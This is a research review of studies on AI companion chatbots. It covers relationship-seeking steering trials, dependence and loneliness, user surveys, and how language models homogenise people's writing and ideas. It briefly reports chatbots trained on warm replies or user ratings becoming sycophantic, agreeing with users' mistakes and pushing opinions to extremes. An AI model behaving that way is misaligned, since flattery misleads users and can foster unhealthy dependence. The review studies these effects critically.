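The experiment used laboratory versions of models, some of them small, and companies' more elaborate training may avoid the problem. No users took part, so it didn't test whether people would notice the errors or enjoy the warm answers more. But it reproduced a choice many developers face, because small companies often build companions by retraining existing models in much this way.

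Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement to the training, such as replies from skilled therapists. These might teach a model to comfort people without accepting their mistakes. But if users gave such replies fewer thumbs-up than simple agreement, later training on their ratings could gradually undo that training.

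## Trials over weeks and surveys of regular users

Most of the evidence so far comes from conversations that lasted minutes. When people talk to the same chatbot day after day, researchers can see whether enjoyment lasts and whether attachment, loneliness or dependence grows.

None of the three main trials varied how closely the chatbot resembled its user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with its user. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the chatbot's voice and the topic of conversation. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), an experiment in Singapore, compared friendly chats with keeping a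 journal. These trials are evidence about warmth and habit, and the appeal of a chatbot that resembles its user might hold up better or worse over time. The closest to a long trial of similarity is Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week comparison of agreeing and neutral chatbots.

### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Kirk and colleagues changed their chatbot from the inside instead of through its prompt. As a language model works, it represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a further list, a steering vector, that pushes these numbers towards relationship-seeking writing, and added it while the model wrote:

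new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences and showed an interest in the user's life. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it kept its default manner. Users find it harder to reverse this kind of change through conversation than to override an instruction. The claimed experiences were only one of many features that changed, and nobody matched them to the individual user.

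The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which is much smaller than leading commercial models. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census, to one of five values of λ. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional or political topics and whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

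After each chat, participants rated how engaging and how likeable the chatbot was from 0 to 100. Both ratings measure enjoyment, not how much people used the chatbot. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions averaged 7.4 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable. The moderate version at λ = 0.5 did best, and people found the strongest one somewhat off-putting, much like Rahman and Desai's most exuberant travel assistant.

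The advantage shrank with time. In the first session the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging. Their ratings then fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19, so by the twentieth session the gap was

11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points

A pleasant first conversation therefore predicted a more pleasant month, but the initial benefit of 11 points was about 50% larger than the average benefit of 7.4. As the gap narrowed, slightly more than half of the change came from people warming to the colder chatbots. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by only about three points, which is mild habituation. These are group averages, so they don't show whether the people who enjoyed the first chat most also had the best month.

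Emotional topics showed a similar pattern. People found the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging in the first session when they discussed emotional topics rather than political ones, but there was no clear difference over the whole month. They also found the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than the political ones. Relationship-seeking had no effect on helpfulness.

Memory of earlier chats did not make the chatbot more engaging or likeable either, although people noticed it easily. People whose chatbot had no memory still rated it as more tailored to them when it was relationship-seeking, by 13 points out of 100. A warm manner can evidently make a chatbot seem tailored to the user even when it isn't.

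### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study motivation distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually rise and fall together, but someone can, for example, keep checking a social media feed that no longer amuses them.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress, or how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. This distress was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking chatbots. It also rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, a little faster at higher λ. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was also steeper at higher λ. On average, people came to want the chatbots more, even as they enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less.

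How far liking and wanting diverged is less certain, because most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People can be sad when any routine they enjoy ends, and that sadness may reflect liking as much as wanting.

Participants' plans are better evidence. After a month, those with a relationship-seeking chatbot were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation had no clear effect a month later. The researchers assigned the versions at random and adjusted for what people had said before the trial. They also let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. But overall, users of the relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to say goodbye than users of the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

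Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had gone up or down.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. But wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.682 × 0.411) would be expected to show both. The actual share was lower, as liking and wanting tended to move together across individuals. Small random changes in a person's ratings could also be enough to place them in any of the four combinations of rising or falling liking and wanting.

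The difference between versions is more informative than the share of people who showed the dependency pattern. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. The test was one-sided, covering only an increase, so its p of 0.025 corresponds to about 0.05 in the usual two-sided test. When people also used the chatbot for emotional conversations, the increase was one in 11, with stronger evidence (p = 0.002).

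The month brought no lasting benefit to offset this. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood slightly straight after a chat, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect also shrank. At the end of the month, their effect on emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, and their effect on loneliness and social connection was not distinguishable from zero. People who had discussed emotional topics ended the month with marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed politics.

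People's beliefs about the chatbot changed more than how they felt. Relationship-seeking shifted their view of it 14.5 points on a scale from tool to friend, and made them somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious.

The level of relationship-seeking that people liked most also produced the most attachment, which matters for ordinary chatbots. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 chatbots released from 2023 to 2025 on this trait. The typical 2025 model scored about λ = 0.28, between the default Llama and the version that people liked and missed most.

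### Voice, topic and time spent

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Their four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use. None of these measures enjoyment, so the trial is evidence about the possible harms of a month's use but not about whether people keep enjoying the chatbot.

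People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. Yet at equal amounts of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who typed. This is another reason not to treat time spent as a sign of dependence.

The version that people got partly determined how long they talked, though. If the engaging voice kept people talking, and talking longer made them more dependent, then comparing people "at equal amounts of use" leaves out some of the harm that the voice did.

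Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell a little over the four weeks across all participants. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than lighter users who had started at the same level. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have used the chatbot more. Dependence was also low early on, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

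One exploratory result concerns similarity. In text chats, ChatGPT revealed about as much personal information, thought and feeling as its user did, whereas in voice chats users revealed less than it did. Fang and colleagues suggest that this closer mirroring in text might explain why typing was associated with more dependence. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the study did not assign people to chatbots that mirrored them more or less, and text and voice differ in many other ways. For instance, people can type in private, and the text version gave more empathetic replies.

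People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it at the end of the month. Fang and colleagues measured both in the final questionnaires, so trust may have led to dependence or resulted from it.

### Friendly chats against a journal

The Singapore experiment was much smaller, with 52 students. On five evenings they talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes, as they would to a friend, and on another five they kept a journal. The order of the two activities was random, and the students rated AI at the end of each week.

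| Rating | After the chats | After the journal | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy of the technology (0–100) | 67.8 | 51.6 | < 0.001 |
| Seeming alive (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.019 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 0.764 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.25 | 0.554 |
| Dependency (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.61 | 0.420 |

Five friendly conversations with ChatGPT made AI seem far more empathetic without making it more likeable or more trusted. But the design may have hidden some effects. About half the students kept the journal second, so they gave their "journal" ratings a week after those conversations, and any liking that lasted would have raised both scores, making the difference between them smaller. With 52 people, the experiment was also too small to reliably detect effects below about d = 0.4.

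The students' self-esteem was slightly lower after the chats than after the journal (2.63 against 2.72 on a four-point scale, p = 0.045). The researchers interpret this to mean that the chats lowered self-esteem and the journal raised it. But they took no measurements at the start, so the journal alone could have caused the difference. Self-esteem was also the only one of their many exploratory wellbeing measures to show a difference, and one such result can easily arise by chance.

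*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* also used a journal as the comparison. In this trial, 296 first-term university students spent two weeks messaging a supportive chatbot named Sam, messaging another student, or writing short journal entries. Only texting a person reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Knowledge at Wharton describes more favourable results, in which people felt less lonely after a 15-minute talk with a warm, upbeat chatbot, and again when they had such talks daily for a week.

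Both findings could be true if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening but doesn't change how lonely someone is over a term. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley, quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks the missing element is the sense of being known by another person. Kirk and colleagues observed a decline in feeling understood, which fits his suggestion. If he is right, even a chatbot that matches its user's temperament may not make them feel known.

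### What regular users report

Trials last weeks, whereas some people have used the same assistant or companion for years. Surveys can reach them, but a single survey cannot show what caused what.

*Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, published by KU News in October 2026, describes a University of Kansas survey of 277 people who use assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike design was linked to lower perceived risk mainly through enjoyment. Andrew Chen, who led the study, argues that people can't inspect the technology, so they judge it by how comfortable it makes them feel.

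The statistics cannot establish that order. Suppose that some people are fond of their assistant, that this fondness correlates at 0.9 with enjoyment and at 0.6 with both finding the voice humanlike and feeling safe, and that nothing else connects the three answers. In a path model, enjoyment would still appear to explain about 73% of the link between a humanlike voice and feeling safe, although neither the voice nor the enjoyment affected anything.

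The survey covered only the risk that people perceived, so it can't show that those who felt safe trusted too much. The KU News headline that users "disregard" risks goes beyond what the survey can show. A humanlike voice is also not necessarily similar to the user's own.

In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked 103 users of the companion app Replika and 101 users of ChatGPT about likeness. All of them had spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot for at least a month.

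| Rating | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the user | 3.47 | 4.87 |
| Trust based on the relationship | 4.03 | 5.72 |
| Trust in performance | 4.49 | 4.54 |
| Love (0–10) | 2.44 | 6.62 |

Compared with ChatGPT users, Replika users felt more similar to their chatbot and trusted it more as a confidant, but they did not trust its performance more. People who feel close to a chatbot may therefore not trust it more in every way. The comparison is loose because people chose which product to use and use the two for different things. Manoli and colleagues also describe the similarity measure as how connected users feel to the chatbot, so it may measure affection rather than similarity.

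They also interviewed 30 of these people. One man, who believed he was mildly autistic, said his way of thinking "seems to align very well" with the AI's, and he valued being able to drop the social mask he wore with people. He also called Replika a "blank slate" that could match and understand him without the baggage of a human partner. His account is about the closest in the interviews to similarity-attraction, though Replika appealed to him partly because it lacked that baggage.

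Other users praised qualities that no person has. One said that ChatGPT tolerates being asked "But why?" for twelve hours a day, which nobody would. A woman whose disability kept her at home valued Replika because it probably wouldn't reject her. When another woman's Replika asked for a break from their relationship, she was heartbroken and deleted the conversation from its memory.

Most Replika users felt real affection for the chatbot but doubted that there was anyone there to receive it. Manoli and colleagues call this "bounded personhood". One man described himself as married to his Replika and took it for walks on his phone, but said it wasn't the same as holding someone's hand.

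All the Replika users interviewed reported benefits for their mental health, but the month-long trial found no clear effect. The way researchers recruit regular users could explain the difference. Manoli and colleagues recruited partly through online groups for fans of each chatbot and required heavy use. If 1,000 people try a companion, 100 feel better and stay, and 900 get bored and leave, a survey of regular users will include only the 100. It will also miss people who were harmed and quit. Another possible explanation is that companions do help a minority, but the benefit doesn't show up in an average over the general population.

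Heavy users are a minority. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their UK participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

### Attachment, addiction or habit

Whether any of this counts as attachment depends on the definition. *Human-AI attachment* reports that some researchers want to keep the definition psychologists use for people. Under that definition, an attached user goes to the chatbot for comfort when upset, feels secure enough because of it to explore the world with more confidence, and feels distress when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues found some signs of attachment in this sense. They measured separation distress, and their questions about reliance relate to seeking comfort, but they did not test whether the chatbot made people more confident elsewhere.

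Addiction is a stronger claim. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review from July 2026, covers work that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review from September 2026, takes emotional dependency on AI companions seriously as a risk but finds that the evidence does not establish it as a clinical disorder.

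Much of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires, which researchers often adapt from scales for addiction to phones or social media. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that scales based on addiction symptoms may not distinguish emotional dependence from functional dependence. A programmer who can't work well without a chatbot and a lonely person who can't sleep without one could both report feeling uneasy when it is unavailable.

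Another problem is that a person can get a middling score for dependency largely by enjoying the chatbot, as the scale used in the Singapore experiment shows. It averages three parts, covering preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal, and one of the preoccupation items is about looking forward to using generative AI. Someone who looks forward to it very much (5), suffers no bad consequences (1) and hardly misses it (2) would score 2.67, almost exactly the average in that experiment. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* argues more generally that researchers must separate satisfying interaction from reliance that the user can no longer control, and that heavy use alone is not a disorder.

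The studies are mostly weak. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical papers on engagement with conversational AI and dependence on it. Sixteen offered lower-grade evidence, six offered moderate evidence, and none ranked higher. Yan selected and graded the papers alone and did not keep full records of the search, so another reviewer might grade them differently.

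Kirk and colleagues doubt that their results fit the usual pattern of addiction. Larger doses of an addictive substance generally deepen dependence, but their most relationship-seeking chatbot put people off. People with severe addictions also continue despite serious harm, and the trial found no such harm in the general population, although chat histories collected by Moore and colleagues show that some individuals are seriously harmed. Kirk and colleagues think displacement may be a better description, meaning that the chatbot takes up time people would otherwise spend on healthier things. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, heavier users did see less of other people by the end, but they may have been using the chatbot in time they would have spent alone anyway.

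## Whether chatbots make their users more alike

A chatbot can also make its users more alike without harming any one of them. Suppose that two people who have never met rate themselves 20 and 80 out of 100 for sociability, and both talk to a chatbot that scores 70. If each moves a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's score, they end up at 25 and 79, and the gap between them falls from 60 to 54.

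The gap would shrink by a tenth wherever the chatbot stood, because both people move towards the same point. If every conversation had this effect,

gap after n conversations = 60 × 0.9ⁿ

and ten conversations would leave a gap of 21. Real homogenisation would probably be slower, since people may drift back between chats, and their friends, families and jobs pull them in different directions.

With a chatbot that mirrors each user, there is no common point to move towards.

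| Chatbot | Users after one conversation | Gap after one | Gap after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both users, at 70 | 25 and 79 | 54 | 21 |
| A copy of each user | 20 and 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Always 10 points more extreme than the user | 19 and 81 | 62 | 80 |

The last row resembles the experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme. A chatbot with one fixed character therefore risks making its users more alike, whereas mirroring each user could entrench their differences. The same chatbot could do both, for example by adopting each user's politics while writing to everyone in the same style.

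*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that long use of a chatbot could lead people to see their own traits as more like the chatbot's, without noticing the change. The evidence for this is thin. Li and colleagues found that the distance between users' self-ratings fell by 5%, but this was after a single nine-minute chat. Researchers have done much more work on people's writing, speech and ideas.

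### Essays written with the same help

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. As a randomly chosen group of them typed, GPT-4o suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

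The similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic averaged 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it (d = 0.44), on a scale where 1 means identical. Essays from the same country also became more alike, but by less. The statistical test of this difference overstates the evidence, as did Li and colleagues' test on pairs of users, because it counts nearly 7,000 pairs of essays by only 118 people.

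In another test, a simple program guessed each writer's country. It was right for 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails, which don't call for national dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with AI.

The Indians' writing changed more than the Americans' did. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Most Indians kept their own choices, but the details in their descriptions changed. One person writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, using AI, wrote about family gatherings and "joyous celebrations".

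This is good evidence that the essays became more alike, but not that the writers did. About half the text in the Indian essays came directly from the suggestions. Two people who accept the same suggested sentence will produce similar essays even if neither has changed their views, their self-concept or the way they write unaided.

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) separates the two more clearly because it includes the same people's unaided writing. Even after people edited a language model's text to suit their own style, the edited texts were much more alike than their unaided writing (g = 1.42, where g is an effect size similar to d). Each edited text resembled other people's edited texts more than its editor's unaided writing. The editors' distinct styles came through only faintly.

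The same distinction applies to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which looked for traces of researchers' native languages in their English abstracts. The researchers' native languages have not changed, but the traces are weaker in abstracts written since language models appeared, and having a model rewrite an abstract weakens them further.

Still, researchers find fairly consistently that people produce more similar documents when they use AI. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer that pooled 19 studies of people working with or without generative AI. People's output was more alike with AI, most of all when they had to come up with ideas for a defined problem. The effect was small but still present in comparisons of real essays and artworks from before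 and after the tools spread.

### After the chatbot has gone

To find out whether a chatbot has changed its users, researchers have to test them without it. A later version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment that did this. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

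People keep using a chatbot's words after the conversation, at least for a few minutes. This is a much smaller change than adopting its opinions or temperament, since saying "mug" instead of "cup" takes no effort. In the map experiment by Derner and colleagues, users also picked up some of the chatbot's words but not its manner.

Yakura and colleagues also searched 824,634 podcast episodes, screened for unscripted talk, for words that ChatGPT favours. They compared the use of each word with that of a mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

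After its initial rise, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its expected level in the same podcasts by April 2026, when the data end. Newer models used it less, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began avoiding it once it became known as a sign of AI writing. Other words, such as "meticulous", are still used more than expected. People can evidently resist an influence they know about, but most of the words ChatGPT uses unusually often never became well known for it.

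A word can also spread without making speech more uniform. Suppose that 95% of speakers say "explore" and 5% say "delve". Two random speakers then choose the same word 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If "delve" rises to 7%, they match only 87% of the time, so speech has become slightly more varied. Speech would begin to grow more uniform only after more than half of speakers said "delve". The podcasts are therefore better evidence that people pick up a chatbot's habits than that people are becoming more alike.

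The study with the longest follow-up, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), was small. In it, 61 students did creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for an object, every day for a week. Of these students, 31 were chosen at random to use ChatGPT from day 2 to day 6. Everyone worked without it on days 1 and 7, and again on day 30. The table shows how similar the ideas were within each group; higher numbers mean more similar ideas.

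| Day | Students given ChatGPT | Students always working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ChatGPT) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.30 to 0.48 |
| 7 (no ChatGPT) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 30 (no ChatGPT) | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Once the students lost access to ChatGPT, their creativity largely returned to the level of the control group, but their ideas remained more alike than the control group's. On day 30 this difference was a little under half its average size on the days they used ChatGPT.

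The gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, which is odd because a lingering effect should fade. Students who had got used to ChatGPT in the laboratory may have kept using it at home, or the difference may be due to chance, since each group had only about 30 people and day 30 had only one task. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that homogenisation persists after use ends, but they call this evidence preliminary because few studies have tested it.

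Some users think AI has changed how they communicate. One person interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of people who take advice from AI on dealing with others, said, "AI taught me new ways to communicate, and I've absorbed those lessons." If many people absorb the same lessons, they will communicate more alike. But nobody has yet tracked users' personalities or self-concept for months to see whether the differences between them shrink.

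### A false alarm on Reddit

The measures in this research can also show homogenisation that never happened. In August 2026, a study of about six million comments from two political forums on Reddit reported that conservatives had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. Its author retracted the finding three months later. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) explains that the similarity score depended on comment length. Cutting the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10 lowered their average similarity from 0.968 to 0.904.

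Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022, which made them look increasingly diverse. When their length levelled off, the apparent diversity stopped growing, which looked like an effect of ChatGPT in the original analysis. Among comments of similar length, the shift shrank to 0.13 standard deviations and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Liu also tracked the same authors over time. In three of the four groups, authors came to write very slightly less like the rest of their group, and in the fourth there was no clear change. This is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT quickly made everyone's writing uniform. However, many of these people may never have used a chatbot to write comments, so it is weak evidence about heavy users.

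Length is unlikely to explain the results of Agarwal and colleagues, whose four groups wrote essays of similar length. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) compared the work of 2,100 people before and after November 2022 and reports that their themes became more alike while their styles became less alike. About a fifth maintained or increased the complexity of their writing. The themes may have converged partly because much of the world started discussing AI at the same time.

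### Different chatbots, similar answers

Using different chatbots would keep people from becoming more alike only if the chatbots differed enough. If the user at 20 talked to a chatbot at 68 and the user at 80 talked to one at 72, the gap between the two users would still fall from 60 to 54.4.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. When the models wrote a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

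These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity close to zero, but they now describe this as only a reference for the scale. Any two answers about iPhone cases will share some vocabulary, so Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence.

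Part of the effect remains after this correction, because the original answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time involved a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this figure exaggerates the problem.

People might also have answered with a river, but neither team collected human answers to compare. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. According to PsyPost, the chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's on every task, and chatbots from the same company gave the most similar answers. Their study is better evidence that switching chatbots offers limited protection against users becoming more alike.

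Developers who train chatbots to give the answers people prefer may make them more alike as well as more agreeable. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) cites a theoretical argument that this training favours familiar answers, so unusual ones become rarer.

### Whether people enjoy the sameness

None of these studies directly links homogenisation to enjoyment. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of those with access used it lightly or not at all, and their essays were about as varied as those of people without access. The rest had it write much of the text, and their essays closely resembled one another.

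The heavy users considered their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access did, yet they were about as satisfied with them. They were also more likely to take a neutral position on the question, but their essays don't show whether their own opinions had become more neutral.

People can therefore be content with work that resembles everyone else's, perhaps because they never see what others wrote. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily, so people who cared little about the essay may have both left the writing to the chatbot and been easy to satisfy. The researchers also asked about satisfaction with the essay, not about how pleasant the chatbot was to work with.

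*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that, across research on creativity, people often rate AI-assisted work as more satisfying even as it becomes more uniform. It cites three studies in which each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much diversity to a collection as one by GPT-4. However, a few of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* worried about losing their uniqueness because others could use the same AI in the same way.

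It is difficult to test directly whether groups that grow more alike enjoy their chats more, because each person's enjoyment can be measured separately but homogenisation can only be measured across a group. Li and colleagues could relate each user's convergence to that user's enjoyment, but they had only one group with personal topics, so they couldn't compare groups. Researchers would need to measure both homogenisation and enjoyment in many groups, some with a shared chatbot and some with varied ones.

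### Useful sameness and ways to restore variety

Shared books, broadcasts and news also make people more alike. Yakura and colleagues found that the use of words such as "pandemic" and "vaccine" in podcasts surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined. In the Reddit forums, left-wing and right-wing comments became much more similar between 2019 and 2022, a period mostly before ChatGPT existed. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that language models differ from earlier tools because they act directly on people's language, perspectives and reasoning. Newspapers and television arguably did that too. A stronger reason for concern is that a few models hold private conversations with hundreds of millions of people, who cannot see how similar their conversations are to other people's.

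Some convergence is helpful. In the picture game, a player who adopts the chatbot's word is easier to understand, and help with formal English can give more opportunities to people who learned it as a second language. But the changes in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment went beyond such help. AI did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian essays, so correcting mistakes cannot explain why they became more like the American ones. Foreign readers would also have learned more from the essays if they had kept the details about Diwali.

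How people use a chatbot also affects how alike their work becomes. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that the AI's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another in meaning than the texts people finally submitted. Editing restored much of the variety, though the final texts were still more alike than texts written without AI in 19 of 28 tests. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who worked with a model that asked them questions had more diverse ideas afterwards than before. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that changing the prompt could make the same model increase the variety of essays instead of reducing it.

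Developers could also vary the chatbot's character. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated an experiment in which seeing one AI-generated idea had made people's stories more alike by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale. With ideas from varied AI personas, the estimated change was −0.49 points, with a margin of error of about one point either way. The study had only 97 writers, but an increase as large as the original one falls outside that margin.

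How well this would work for personality depends on whether people keep the same chatbot. Suppose each user gets a chatbot whose character comes at random from a range as wide as that of the users themselves, and again moves a tenth of the way towards it in each conversation. Then

spread after n conversations = original spread × √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r = 0.9ⁿ

If each user's chatbot had a randomly chosen character, the spread among users after ten conversations would be 74% of what it was originally, compared with 35% if they all shared one chatbot. But the extra variety would come from new differences between users, because each would still have moved about two thirds of the way towards their chatbot's character.

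Mirroring users would preserve the differences between them, and the experiments suggest that users would like it, at least for opinions. Eder and colleagues ask how much of people's satisfaction with personalised AI will come from its sharing their views. If most of it does, companies that personalise chatbots to please users will tend to reduce homogenisation by entrenching disagreements. A chatbot could instead match a user's preferred tone and level of detail while presenting the same evidence to everyone, though nobody has tested whether people would enjoy that as much.
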